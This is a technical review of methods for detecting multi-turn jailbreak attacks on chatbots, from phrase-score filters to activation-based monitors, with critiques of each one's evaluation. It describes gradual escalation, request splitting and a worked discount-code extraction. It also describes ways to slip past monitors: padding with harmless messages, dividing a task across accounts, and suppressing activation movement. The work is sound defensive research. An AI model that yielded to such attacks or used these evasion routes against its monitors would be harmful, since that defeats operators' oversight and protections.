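Suppose a user sends three harmless messages, tells the assistant to switch roles, and then claims an administrator has approved. After the fourth message, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 · ¼, or 0.61. After the fifth, it is 0.5 + 0.45 · ⅖ + 0.15, or 0.83, and the filter blocks the session. If the same two messages follow eighteen harmless ones, the final score is only 0.695, and the filter doesn't block it. An attacker can therefore lower the score by sending more harmless messages first. CUSUM doesn't have this weakness, because its total can't fall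 below zero however many harmless messages come first.

Sending nearly the same long message several times in a row also adds 0.7 to the score, which is enough to trigger a block without any suspicious phrase. Corll bases this on the argument that multi-turn attacks are largely repeated attempts. The rule could also catch someone who keeps resending a long prompt with small corrections.

The method detected 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8%, and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of which were real chats with ChatGPT. Many of the false alarms involved role-play or fiction. The detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method would detect real attacks, because Corll assembled almost all of the test attacks from sentences in the categories the filter looks for. The method detected none of the attacks in two other datasets, one of Crescendo-style attacks and one of social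 engineering, which Corll leaves out of the main result as beyond the method's scope.

The results also depend heavily on the chosen constants. Raising the factor on *m* from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77% to 90%, because a session that matched a category of weight 0.3 on every turn now scored exactly 0.7. Corll says the tuning used separate data, but the chart of the tuning runs has the same number of conversations and the same best F1 as the final test. The final figures may therefore be optimistic even for attacks of this kind.

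#### Drift, disclosure and refusals

Phrase lists can't detect a change of subject. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses three broader signals to track what it calls conversational risk accumulation. The first is drift, which compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) of the user's original purpose and the current state of the conversation. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction).

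For the second signal, the monitor records which sensitive attributes of each person, organisation or other item the replies have revealed. If all attributes are equally sensitive and the monitor tracks a single item, the score is the cube of the share revealed. Suppose the shop lists the percentage, the pattern and the word as the three attributes of its code. The score is then 0.04 after turn 5, 0.30 after turn 6 and 1 after turn 8, the closure turn. This comes close to a sufficiency test without using a language model, but someone has to list the parts of the secret in advance.

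The third signal is the trend in refusals over the last six turns, which should fall if the user is wearing the assistant down. In the discount-code session it would stay almost flat, since the assistant refuses at turns 3 and 7. A keyword list detects the refusals. When Mishra and colleagues compared the list with Llama Guard's labels on 200 turns, the two agreed 11.5% of the time, which was no better than chance for those labels.

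A weighted sum of the three signals worked poorly. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session, was 0.60 on the researchers' first benchmark, compared with 0.5 for chance. When they compared 750 attacks with 132 real chats of the same length, it was only 0.08. The harmless users changed the subject more often, so their chats had more drift. Disclosures were misleading too, because harmless questions about Marie Curie and other famous people produced more names than attempts to collect details about a private person.

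### A memory that carries over between turns

A recurrent network can learn how to combine signals, which a fixed sum can't. It keeps a list of numbers, the state, and updates it after each turn without rereading earlier turns. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, who work at the security company Highflame, apply such a network to embeddings of the user's messages. The update is

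*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) · *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* · *n*(*t*)

where *h* is the state and *n* is a proposed new state based on the latest message and the old state. The network calculates *z* separately for each number in the state. A *z* near 0 preserves what it has stored, and a *z* near 1 replaces it. The final classifier also receives the latest embedding directly, so that a blatant request doesn't get lost among milder ones.

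On 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext detected 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were right, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best other detector, and it took 19 milliseconds per turn. However, the attacks came from red-teaming collections, while the harmless conversations came from ordinary chat, instruction and tool-use datasets. A detector could exploit differences in style or subject between the two groups. The matched dialogues used for TurnGate make this harder.

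DeepContext flagged attacks after an average of 4.24 turns, in attacks with a median length of seven turns. Albrethsen and colleagues take this as evidence that it reacts before the user explicitly asks for something harmful. The average doesn't establish that, because the test doesn't label the turn in which the user makes the explicit request. The average also excludes missed attacks. Qwen3Guard, another guardrail, had a lower average of 3.12 turns but caught only 36% of the attacks.

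Mishra and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on their three signals and a few other features. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the first benchmark, but only 0.83 after a language model had paraphrased the templates behind the conversations, so part of the original score had come from recognising stock sentences. They then trained a version whose state was meant to reveal as little as possible about the type of attack under way, and it scored 0.92 on both benchmarks.

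Neither version detected unfamiliar types of attack well. In the best set of results, training on four types and testing on a fifth gave an average AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.26 for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments, the type most like the discount-code session, which means harmless sessions usually scored higher than these attacks.

The thresholds were also fragile. On 750 human-written attacks and 222 real chats, the first network had an AUROC of 0.92, but the threshold set on synthetic sessions caught only 21% of the attacks. The later version, trained on all five types, flagged all 1,000 harmless chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues present the second threshold as ready for deployment. It is only 0.016 above the first, so a slight change in how customers write could bring back the false alarms.

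A simpler alternative is to give a guardrail the full transcript at every turn. Albrethsen and colleagues found that more history didn't improve detection and often made it worse. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an F1 of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns. The researchers suggest that harmless material dilutes the signal. But TurnGate also reads the full conversation and did much better than untrained monitors, so training may matter more than the amount of text.

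### The shape of the path, and its length

Ozmen and Majumdar treat the embeddings of successive messages as points on a path. They measure the path's total length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, and directness, which is the distance divided by the length. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and a conversation moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The path would be 3 units long, its endpoints would be 2.24 units apart, and its directness would be 0.75. Other features include the average step length, whether the path returns to earlier regions, when unusual values occur, and how long a value keeps falling.

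With these features, PsychoPass predicted which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.99. Almost all of this performance came from the number of turns. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

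The same problem appears in CoSafe, a dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined. Its gradual attacks all have three turns and its comparison sessions all have one, so a detector can separate them perfectly by counting turns. A detector tested on sessions of unequal length may have learned very little about how attacks develop.

Every conversation in the PsychoPass test was an attack, and the classifier only had to predict which would succeed, so even the lower score doesn't measure how well it detects attacks. A harmless customer's conversation might follow a path much like that of a successful or failed attack. The six-turn requirement also removed most of the successful attacks, leaving about 640 of some 5,200, all of which were slow to succeed.

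### The price of deciding early

For a live alarm, the important question is how much of the signal is available before the end. Ozmen and Majumdar shortened their six-turn conversations and trained the classifier again at each length:

| Turns read | AUROC, PsychoPass | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

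The decline is gentle, but it starts from a low level. With two turns, 31% of the attacks that the classifier predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in the sample. The comparison with Llama Guard is also a little unfair. Llama Guard is designed to flag harmful content, and a guardrail that correctly flagged every attack would score 0.5 here because it wouldn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

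Kumar and Cummings (2026), in *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, compared attacks with harmless conversations. They had a language model write sets of five indirect questions about making a bomb, and 52 people rated how deceptive the questions seemed. People gave higher ratings when they saw the questions as a set than one at a time. A small classifier then used seven features of the questions' embeddings, such as how widely the questions surround the forbidden topic and how similar they are to each other.

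The test set had 18 deceptive and 45 harmless question sets. Given all five questions in a set, the classifier caught 16 of the deceptive sets, with a precision (the share of alarms that were right) of 0.80. Given only the first three, it still caught 16, but precision fell to 0.64. These figures imply that deciding two turns earlier raised the number of false alarms from 4 to 9, or from 9% to 20% of the harmless sets.

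It is uncertain how often the classifier raises false alarms. When Kumar and Cummings reworded the three-question sets, the classifier caught every attack with a precision of 0.75, which shows that a few cases can change the result considerably. Most of the harmless sets came from general conversations, so the test hardly covers difficult cases such as a chemistry student asking innocent questions about explosives. The classifier also has to be given the forbidden topic in advance.

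### What each detector can locate

The methods aim at different events, so an alarm doesn't mean the same thing in each case.

| Detector | Measured each turn | How turns combine | Target | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | User's messages and replies, including the undelivered one | A language model rereads everything | Closure turn | A decision to pass or block each reply |
| PsychoPass | Embeddings of messages and replies | Shape of the path | Whether the attack will succeed | A score for the session so far |
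| DeepContext | Embedding of the user's message | Recurrent state | Whether the session is an attack | A running risk score |
| Peak + Accumulation | Matches with suspicious phrases | Worst turn plus persistence and variety | Whether the session is an attack | A running risk score |
| Conversational risk accumulation | Drift, disclosures and refusals | Weighted sum or recurrent state | Whether the session is an attack | A running risk score |
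| Kumar and Cummings | Embedding of each question | Shape of the set, ignoring order | Whether the set is deceptive | One verdict for the set |

Of the six methods, only TurnGate learns from labels that mark which turn to block. The turn at which a running score crosses its threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and may not match any event in the conversation. None of the six works backwards from an alarm to estimate when the shift began, as CUSUM can.

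Mishra and colleagues come closest to studying the start of an attack. Their benchmark marks the turn where the adversarial pattern begins, which roughly matches the first pivoting turn. But they train their network with one label for the whole session, applied to every turn. Training therefore penalizes a low score at turn 1 of an attack even if nothing suspicious has happened yet, although early turns count for less. They report that the version with an AUROC of 0.92 raised its alarm with an average of 3.65 of eight turns left, which doesn't measure how long after the onset the alarm came.

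A method's input also limits which events it can detect. DeepContext and the classifier from Kumar and Cummings use only the user's messages. That may be enough to recognise an attacker, but they can't identify closure or compliance, which depend on the model's replies. All six methods use only text, whereas activation classifiers use a model's internal activations.

These methods can't be ranked by their published scores, because the tests vary so much in difficulty. Three of the studies tested Qwen3Guard. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext test and 21% in the TurnGate test. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, a version less than a tenth that size read whole transcripts and had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both the synthetic sessions and the human-written attacks.

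## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

A company that runs its own language model can monitor the model's internal activations as well as the text of a conversation. For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation, a long list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, one activation has 5,376 numbers. An activation classifier is a small model that uses these numbers to estimate whether an attack is under way.

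The activation at the end of a message depends on everything before it, because the model uses the earlier text to predict what comes next. In the discount-code session, a question about the theme of the current staff offer would mean little at turn 1. By turn 8, the model has explained how the shop makes up its codes, and its activation could reflect the connection between that explanation and the question, even though the question looks as harmless as before. A detector that reads activations might therefore detect steering that isn't visible in any single message.

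But context can mislead such a detector too. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), activations formed a distinct group when the model received only the last message of a Crescendo attack. When it also received earlier turns, the activations moved toward those of harmless requests. The researchers suggest that Crescendo may work because the model represents each request as harmless and so complies.

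*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports similar evidence from a related signal. Its detector calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely start to the reply, and compares that change with the one typical of harmful prompts. When the detector read three user messages at a time, successful Crescendo attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats (an AUROC of 0.31). A classifier that uses only the position of the model's internal state could fail in the same way. One that measures how far the state moves may do better, because movement toward the harmless region also counts.

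### Five measures of movement

Kulkarni's method, Latent Adversarial Detection, is based on movement. At each user message, it feeds the whole conversation so far into the monitored model and saves the activation of the last token at one middle-to-late layer. If *v*(*t*) is the activation at turn *t*, the five measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | *d*(*t*) = ‖*v*(*t*) − *v*(*t* − 1)‖ | Distance moved since the last turn |
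| Cosine similarity | *v*(*t*) · *v*(*t* − 1) / (‖*v*(*t*)‖ ‖*v*(*t* − 1)‖) | How closely the two activations point the same way |
| Cumulative drift | *C*(*t*) = *d*(2) + … + *d*(*t*) | Length of the whole path so far |
| Acceleration | *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t* − 1) | Whether the movement is speeding up |
| Mean drift | *C*(*t*) / (*t* − 1) | Average distance per turn |

Suppose the activation moves 3 units at each of turns 2, 3 and 4, and 8 units at turn 5. At turn 5, cumulative drift is 17, acceleration is 5 and mean drift is 4.25.

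Kulkarni expects attacks to have long paths because an attacker first builds trust, then pivots, then escalates, and each phase moves the activation somewhere new. The direction of movement varied between attacks, but the total path length was consistently high. Kulkarni calls this pattern "adversarial restlessness".

The classifier combines 300 small decision trees. At each turn it receives the activation and the five measures, and it flags the session if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

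#### Detection on synthetic sessions

Kulkarni trained the classifier on 1,125 synthetic sessions, with each turn labelled benign, pivoting or adversarial, and tested it on 797 others. The harmless sessions covered subjects such as hacking and power grid security, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a dangerous topic.

On Gemma, the activation alone detected 76.2% of the attacks. Adding the five measures raised this to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The measures without the activation detected 89.6%. Kulkarni gives no false positive rate for the activation alone, so part of the rise could come from flagging more sessions of every kind. Kulkarni also reports detection of at least 97% for each of the six types of attack, which is impossible if the overall rate was 93.8%. The figures probably come from different versions of the classifier.

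The activation still matters for avoiding false alarms. In a separate comparison, classifiers that used only the five measures flagged 57% to 74% of harmless sessions. Long paths seem to be common in attacks, but they are also common in harmless conversations.

### Early alarms when the attacker pivots slowly

In the original synthetic attacks, which had 1.9 pivoting turns on average, the classifiers flagged only 22% to 26% of attacks before the first openly adversarial turn. Kulkarni then generated 329 sessions with longer pivoting phases:

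| Monitored model | Flagged early, short pivoting | Flagged early, long pivoting | Average lead, long pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 66% | 1.25 turns |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 77% | 1.50 turns |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 80% | 1.64 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 83% | 1.56 turns |

Some improvement would happen by chance, because a longer session gives the classifier more turns in which to raise an alarm before the adversarial phase. But if each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about the rate on harmless turns in a later test, fourteen turns would produce an alarm in only 25% of sessions. The pivoting probably triggered most of the early alarms.

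The alarms still come late relative to the start of pivoting. The longer phases averaged 6.7 pivoting turns, so a lead of 1.6 turns puts the typical alarm about five turns after pivoting began. In the sample sessions, each user message and each reply is numbered as a separate turn. If the lead figures use the same numbering, 1.6 turns is less than one full exchange.

Detection also depended on the type of attack. When the pivoting phase was short, the classifier for Llama flagged 44% of gradual escalations early, but only 15% of attacks that misused the assistant's tools. For the tool attacks, the alarm came on average after the first adversarial turn. Kulkarni suggests that a request to use a tool looks much like ordinary work.

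The labels are one source of uncertainty. When three other language models relabelled 531 turns without seeing the original labels, they identified between 65% and 86% of the turns originally labelled as pivoting. Kulkarni takes this difficulty as a reason to read activations instead of text. But the classifier was trained and tested on the original labels, so an error about where pivoting began affects both the training and the test.

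### Failure on real conversations

A classifier trained only on the synthetic sessions flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kulkarni attributes this to synthetic data being less diverse than real conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports the same problem with another method, where a threshold that flagged 9% of synthetic harmless conversations flagged 91% of 2,000 real ones.

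Kulkarni then added 1,200 LMSYS chats and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark with seven multi-turn strategies, to the training data. On a mixed test set, detection ranged from 85.3% to 89.4% across the four monitored models, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 4.0%. These are the results for Qwen, which did best:

| Test sessions | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
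| Synthetic | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| LMSYS | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 100% | None in the test |
| All three | 89.4% | 2.4% |

The overall detection rate is high mainly because only 166 of the 963 attacks came from LMSYS, where the classifier missed almost half. The false positive rates are also inconsistent. The test included 634 harmless LMSYS chats, so the 5.4% rate for that source means about 34 false alarms, but the overall rate of 2.4% would mean only 20 across all 834 harmless sessions. The rates by source imply about 4.6% overall, so 2.4% may be too low, and even a low rate could produce many false alarms on a busy service.

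The perfect score on SafeDialBench also overstates how well the classifiers detect attacks. Every SafeDialBench session is an attack, so a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the dataset's style. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of the training data, detection on it fell to 0%. Leaving out LMSYS made the classifiers flag every LMSYS chat, harmless or not. The classifiers seem to have learned more about where a session came from than about attacks in general.

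Kulkarni also reports that drift spiked to 2 to 14 times the harmless level in the synthetic attacks but stayed at 1.3 to 1.9 times that level throughout the real attacks from LMSYS, which showed no clear transitions between phases. Kulkarni attributes the difference to the age of the LMSYS data, since people in 2023 mostly attacked chatbots without a method, and expects structured attacks to become more common. That may be right, but so far the clearest shifts in activations come from sessions that a language model wrote to a three-phase template.

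These tests also differ from live use because nobody attacked the four monitored models. The models read finished conversations, written by a language model on request or held with other chatbots, nearly half of them with Vicuna-13b. The activations therefore reflect how a model reads an attack that wasn't directed at it, and the tests don't show whether they would look the same while the model was giving way to an attack.

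#### Three labels or two

Kulkarni argues that the pivoting label is essential. With three labels on individual turns, the classifiers detected 96% to 98% of synthetic attacks and flagged 0.5% to 2% of harmless sessions. With one label per session, they detected every attack but flagged 50% to 59% of harmless sessions.

The second result is easy to explain. If a whole session is labeled an attack, the classifier learns that its polite opening questions are adversarial, and then flags everyone who opens politely. But the comparison changed both the number of categories and whether each turn had its own label. Kulkarni doesn't report a version that labels every turn as either benign or adversarial, which would show whether the pivoting label itself helps. Turn labels are clearly worth having, but the case for using three categories instead of two is weaker.

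### Does path length measure session length?

Cumulative drift never falls, because each turn adds a distance. A harmless chat that moves 3 units per turn has the same cumulative drift after twenty turns as an attack that moves 6 units per turn has after ten. Cumulative drift can therefore act as a proxy for the number of turns, which helps a detector if attacks run longer than harmless sessions or if adversarial turns usually come late.

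Ozmen and Majumdar saw this with text embeddings. When they removed the number of turns from their classifier's inputs, the classifier relied on path length instead, and its performance hardly changed. They recommend reporting results both with and without equal session lengths.

The timing of the attacks makes the problem worse in Kulkarni's data. The synthetic attacks became openly adversarial about 81% of the way through (compared with 26% in LMSYS), so cumulative drift had most of the session to build up. A classifier that had learned to associate a long path with an attack would miss many early LMSYS attacks and flag long harmless chats. This could explain part of the 99.1%, though Kulkarni didn't test it.

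Kulkarni's main control was to remove the turn number from the inputs, which raised detection by 1.2 percentage points. However, the remaining inputs still contain enough information to recover the turn number, *t*. Mean drift is cumulative drift divided by *t* − 1, so dividing cumulative drift by mean drift gives *t* − 1. Decision trees don't divide, but they can approximate the result from the two values.

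Another control capped the text at 4,096 tokens, which limits how much the model reads but not how many turns contribute to the path. The better evidence comes from sorting the LMSYS chats by length:

| Length of LMSYS chat | Attacks detected | Harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11 to 20 turns | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 turns or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

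After mixed training, the classifier isn't just measuring length, because it flagged the longest harmless chats least often, and a detector that only counted turns would flag them most often. But it also detected the fewest attacks in long chats, probably because harmless chats of that length have long paths too. The headline figures come from the synthetic sessions, for which there is no breakdown by length and no test with attacks and harmless sessions of equal length.

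A simple threshold on cumulative drift, which uses only path length, detected 99% to 100% of attacks on the mixed test set but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless sessions, depending on the model.

Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who tries to keep the activation still, by moving the activations of adversarial turns part of the way back toward the previous turn. Detection fell below half only when this removed 80% to 90% of the movement. Real attackers can change activations only through the words they choose, and nobody has yet tested how much of the movement careful wording could avoid.

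### SafeDream and its simulated futures

SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues, is designed to raise an alarm before the compliance point, which a panel of three safety classifiers identifies. At each turn, before the model answers, it takes an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and compresses its 3,584 numbers into a "safety state" of 69 numbers. Five of these measure how far the activation points in directions that earlier research linked to refusals. SafeDream learns from training data how to compute the other 64.

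A small network turns the safety state into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. Its training target was the share of the three classifiers that flagged the reply, so one flag counts as a third. SafeDream then converts the score to log-odds and adds up the evidence with CUSUM:

Λ(*t*) = log( *r*(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) )

*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + Λ(*t*) − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If harmless turns usually score 0.1, κ is about −2.2. A turn at 0.1 then adds nothing to *G*, a turn at 0.3 adds 1.35, and a turn at 0.5 adds 2.2. SafeDream raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold *A*.

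In doubtful cases, where *G* is below *A* but above a set fraction of it, SafeDream simulates what could happen next. A second network predicts the next safety state from the conversation so far and the user's next message. It plays out eight futures with messages picked at random from recorded attacks, and eight with messages from harmless conversations. Each future lasts three turns. SafeDream then compares the two groups:

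*V*(*t*) = average final *G* in the attack futures − average final *G* in the harmless futures

The alarm goes off early if *V* passes a threshold of its own, because a vulnerable conversation is expected to go very differently depending on the user's next messages, while a safe one would end up in about the same place. Using attack futures alone, with no comparison, raised the false positive rate on the main benchmark from 7.9% to 25.6%.

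#### Results on three benchmarks

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with three methods that retrain the model to resist attacks (TARS, X-Boundary and Circuit Breaker) and five guardrails. For the retrained models, a refusal counted as an alarm. Each cell gives the average lead over the compliance point in turns, then the false positive rate:

| Method | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
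|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.11 / 7.9% | 1.20 / 6.6% | 1.06 / 8.0% |
| TARS | 0.38 / 5.9% | 0.55 / 5.7% | 0.31 / 4.2% |
| X-Boundary | 0.33 / 7.0% | 0.37 / 9.4% | 0.28 / 9.1% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.25 / 9.4% | 0.42 / 7.1% | 0.23 / 8.4% |
| SelfDefend | −0.07 / 22.0% | −0.18 / 11.5% | −0.35 / 23.8% |
| GuardReasoner | −0.18 / 14.7% | −0.23 / 13.7% | −0.39 / 13.9% |
| BingoGuard | −0.45 / 17.6% | −0.55 / 13.2% | −0.36 / 17.8% |
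| WildGuard | −0.53 / 22.4% | −0.89 / 17.7% | −0.68 / 19.4% |
| R2-Guard | −0.59 / 18.8% | −0.64 / 16.9% | −0.41 / 13.7% |

SafeDream had the longest lead on all three benchmarks, and its false positive rate was close to those of the retrained models. But TARS raised fewer false alarms on all three, and a detector can gain lead by tolerating more false alarms. For example, removing CUSUM raised SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train to 1.49 turns and its false positive rate to 13.8%. A fair comparison would first set every method to the same false positive rate. Some of the guardrails were also at a disadvantage. WildGuard, for instance, judged whether the reply was harmful, so it could hardly raise a correct alarm before a harmful reply.

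The simulated futures appear to provide about half of the lead, which fell to 0.53 turns without them. But the false positive rate also rose to 10.2%, and removing the simulation can't have caused that by itself, because the simulation can only add alarms. The version without it must also have had different thresholds or a differently trained risk score, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the simulation.

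Yan and colleagues also tested whether the order of turns matters. Shuffling the turns lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.63, and a network that read each turn separately scored 0.52, close to chance. This supports the idea that attacks progress in a way that single turns don't reveal. But the near-chance score is hard to reconcile with another of their results. SafeDream still detected 83% of attacks, with 9.8% false positives, after they removed the network that predicts the next state, which they say reduces SafeDream to classifying single turns.

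#### How the compliance point affects the lead

SafeDream's lead depends heavily on how many classifiers have to agree. On XGuard-Train, it was 1.54 turns if all three had to flag the reply and 1.11 if two did. If one was enough, the lead was −1.53, meaning that on average a classifier had already flagged a reply about a turn and a half before SafeDream raised its alarm. XGuard-Train dialogues last only about five turns, so a turn and a half is a large part of the conversation.

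The harmless dialogues can't correct for this. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks and with a similar number of turns, which controls well for both. But Yan and colleagues regenerated any dialogue in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn. A simple rule that raised an alarm at the first flag from any of the three would therefore have a lead of about 2.6 turns and no false alarms on this benchmark.

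Such a rule will probably do worse on real chats, where harmless users do get flagged. SafeDream may do worse there too. Yan and colleagues didn't test it on conversations with real harmless users, where Kulkarni's first classifier failed.

### A running total with no tendency to fall

Yan and colleagues justify their use of CUSUM with Moustakides' proof, which holds only for the exact log-likelihood ratio. SafeDream subtracts the harmless average instead, so its total wanders at random during harmless turns, with no tendency to fall. The floor at zero keeps the total from becoming negative but doesn't stop it from rising.

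The table compares the two cases, using a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores. The threshold is in standard deviations of a single turn's score.

| Threshold | Turns between false alarms, no tendency to fall | Turns between false alarms, total falls by half a standard deviation per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 38 | about 940 |
| 10 | about 125 | about 141,000 |

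This weakness is hard to see in short tests. If the score has no tendency to fall and the threshold is 5, only about 2% of harmless five-turn sessions would trigger a false alarm, but about three quarters of fifty-turn sessions would. SafeDream's false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0% come mostly from short dialogues, so they are weak evidence about false alarms in long conversations.

The proof also doesn't apply because each risk score comes from an activation that reflects the whole conversation so far, so one suspicious turn can raise later scores too.

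Whether the problem arises in practice depends on values that Yan and colleagues' paper doesn't give. The main text defines κ as the harmless average and refers readers to an appendix for the choice of settings. The appendix lists training details such as the learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't give κ, the threshold *A*, the fraction that starts the simulation or the threshold for *V*, or explain how they were chosen. If the team set κ somewhat above the harmless average, the total would tend to fall and false alarms would be much rarer in long sessions.

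### NeuroFilter and movement in one direction

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) measures movement differently, in a detector that protects private information held by an AI agent. In the main test, the agent knows a patient's medical record and talks to someone from an insurance company, who is allowed to ask about the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the record.

Das and Fioretto call the change in activation from one turn to the next the activation velocity. They train a linear classifier to find the direction *w* that best separates the velocities of attacks from those of harmless conversations, and then add up the movement in that direction:

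*C*(*t*) = Σ over *k* ≤ *t* of (*v*(*k*) − *v*(*k* − 1)) · *w* = (*v*(*t*) − *v*(0)) · *w*

The intermediate activations cancel out, so NeuroFilter's total depends only on the starting and current positions. If a conversation moves 3 units along *w* and then 3 units back, the total is 0, while the path length in Kulkarni's method is 6. The total doesn't grow just because a session continues, but it also doesn't show when a user has pushed toward the secret and then retreated.

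In the insurance test, NeuroFilter caught every attack within the first three of twenty turns on three models. With the alarm threshold at zero, so that any net movement along *w* counted, it also caught every attack by two other automated attackers, Crescendo and GOAT, within five turns. With a threshold fitted to the training attacks, detection took up to seven turns.

The test used only 80 sessions, half of them for training. Das and Fioretto list the false positive rate as 0.05%, but a single false alarm among at most 40 harmless sessions would make the rate at least 2.5%. The 0.05 is probably a fraction rather than a percentage, which would make the rate 5%.

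Attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces were harder to detect. On a benchmark of 450 such attacks and 450 harmless sessions, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is still promising, because these attacks are the hardest to detect with text filters.

NeuroFilter isn't trained to detect a shift, however, because its training labels mark every turn of an attack as part of the attack. An alarm at turn 2 or 3 means the attacker already differed from a harmless caller at the start. That is useful if attackers give themselves away early, but it wouldn't help with a customer who starts out honestly and decides to attack at turn 4.

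### Access to the model and retraining

All three methods need the model's activations, which can be recorded by the developer of a closed model or by a company that runs an open model on its own servers. A company that accesses a closed model through an API normally can't record them, so it would have to rely on its provider or on detectors that read text.

For those with access to the model's activations, these detectors take little computing time. Kulkarni estimates that detection adds about 100 milliseconds per turn and that retraining takes under 30 seconds on an ordinary processor once the activations are stored. SafeDream's simulations add less than 100 milliseconds when they run. NeuroFilter added 0.06 milliseconds when Das and Fioretto measured it, because it reuses activations the model already computes.

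The classifiers don't carry over from one model to another. When Kulkarni trained classifiers on one model's five measures and tested them on another's, the average F1 was about 0.50, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 when training and testing used the same model. SafeDream's layer and refusal directions are specific to its model family, and Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model. Das and Fioretto trained a single-message version of NeuroFilter on Qwen 2.5 7B, and its accuracy dropped at most layers even when they applied it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They recommend retraining after any fine-tuning.

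A change of subject can require retraining too. The directions NeuroFilter learned for medical records and for appointment calendars were almost perpendicular, so a classifier trained on one would be nearly useless for the other.

Google DeepMind now uses activation classifiers to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They were informed by the findings of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested such classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks, including multi-turn conversations. Existing designs failed when inputs went from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but they generalised broadly only when also trained on varied data. Combining the classifiers with a language model prompted to judge the conversation gave the best accuracy with little computation.

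Labelled conversations are therefore likely to cost more than computing. Kulkarni suggests that a deployment could start with about 1,000 synthetic sessions and as few as 20 labelled real ones, but the classifier with the 2.4% false positive rate was trained on 1,200 real chats. A shop can easily collect harmless chats, but attacks are harder to collect because few customers try to steal a discount code. Someone would also have to read each attempt and decide where the pivoting began.

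## Attacks spread over several sessions or accounts

Most of the detectors described so far analyze one session at a time. Suppose the user in the discount-code example sends turns 1 to 4 on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday with turn 5. Monday's session contains only polite questions, and Tuesday's begins with pivoting. The shift happens between the two sessions, so a detector that analyzes each one separately can't find it.

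Such a monitor might still flag Tuesday's session. CUSUM compares each turn with ordinary customers' turns, and its running total was zero after turn 4, so it would still raise its alarm at turn 7. Dividing the task among accounts is a bigger problem. Suppose three people each open a chat and send one question, taken from turns 5, 6 and 8. With the scores used earlier, these questions add 1.6, 2.6 and 3.2 to the totals of their own sessions, and none reaches the threshold of 4.6. If a monitor linked the three sessions, its total would reach 7.4, but only at the last question, which completes the code. That total is optimistic, because a question about an offer's theme would probably score lower in a chat where nobody had mentioned codes.

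### What becomes visible at each observation scope

*SoK* distinguishes three observation scopes for a monitor:

| Observation scope | What the monitor reads | Attacks that become visible |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | The current message and reply | Open requests for something forbidden |
| One session | The whole conversation | Gradual escalation and repeated attempts in one chat |
| Linked sessions | Several sessions or accounts together | Tasks divided among sessions, and parallel chats that try different routes |

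Safety checks without memory miss intent that an attacker spreads over independent queries. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety monitor for AI agents, detected none of 95 turns at which a session became unsafe when it ran without memory. When it also tracked what that same session had exposed, the permissions gained and the number of unsafe attempts, it detected all 95. It raised no false alarms on 25 harmless sessions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of around 10%.

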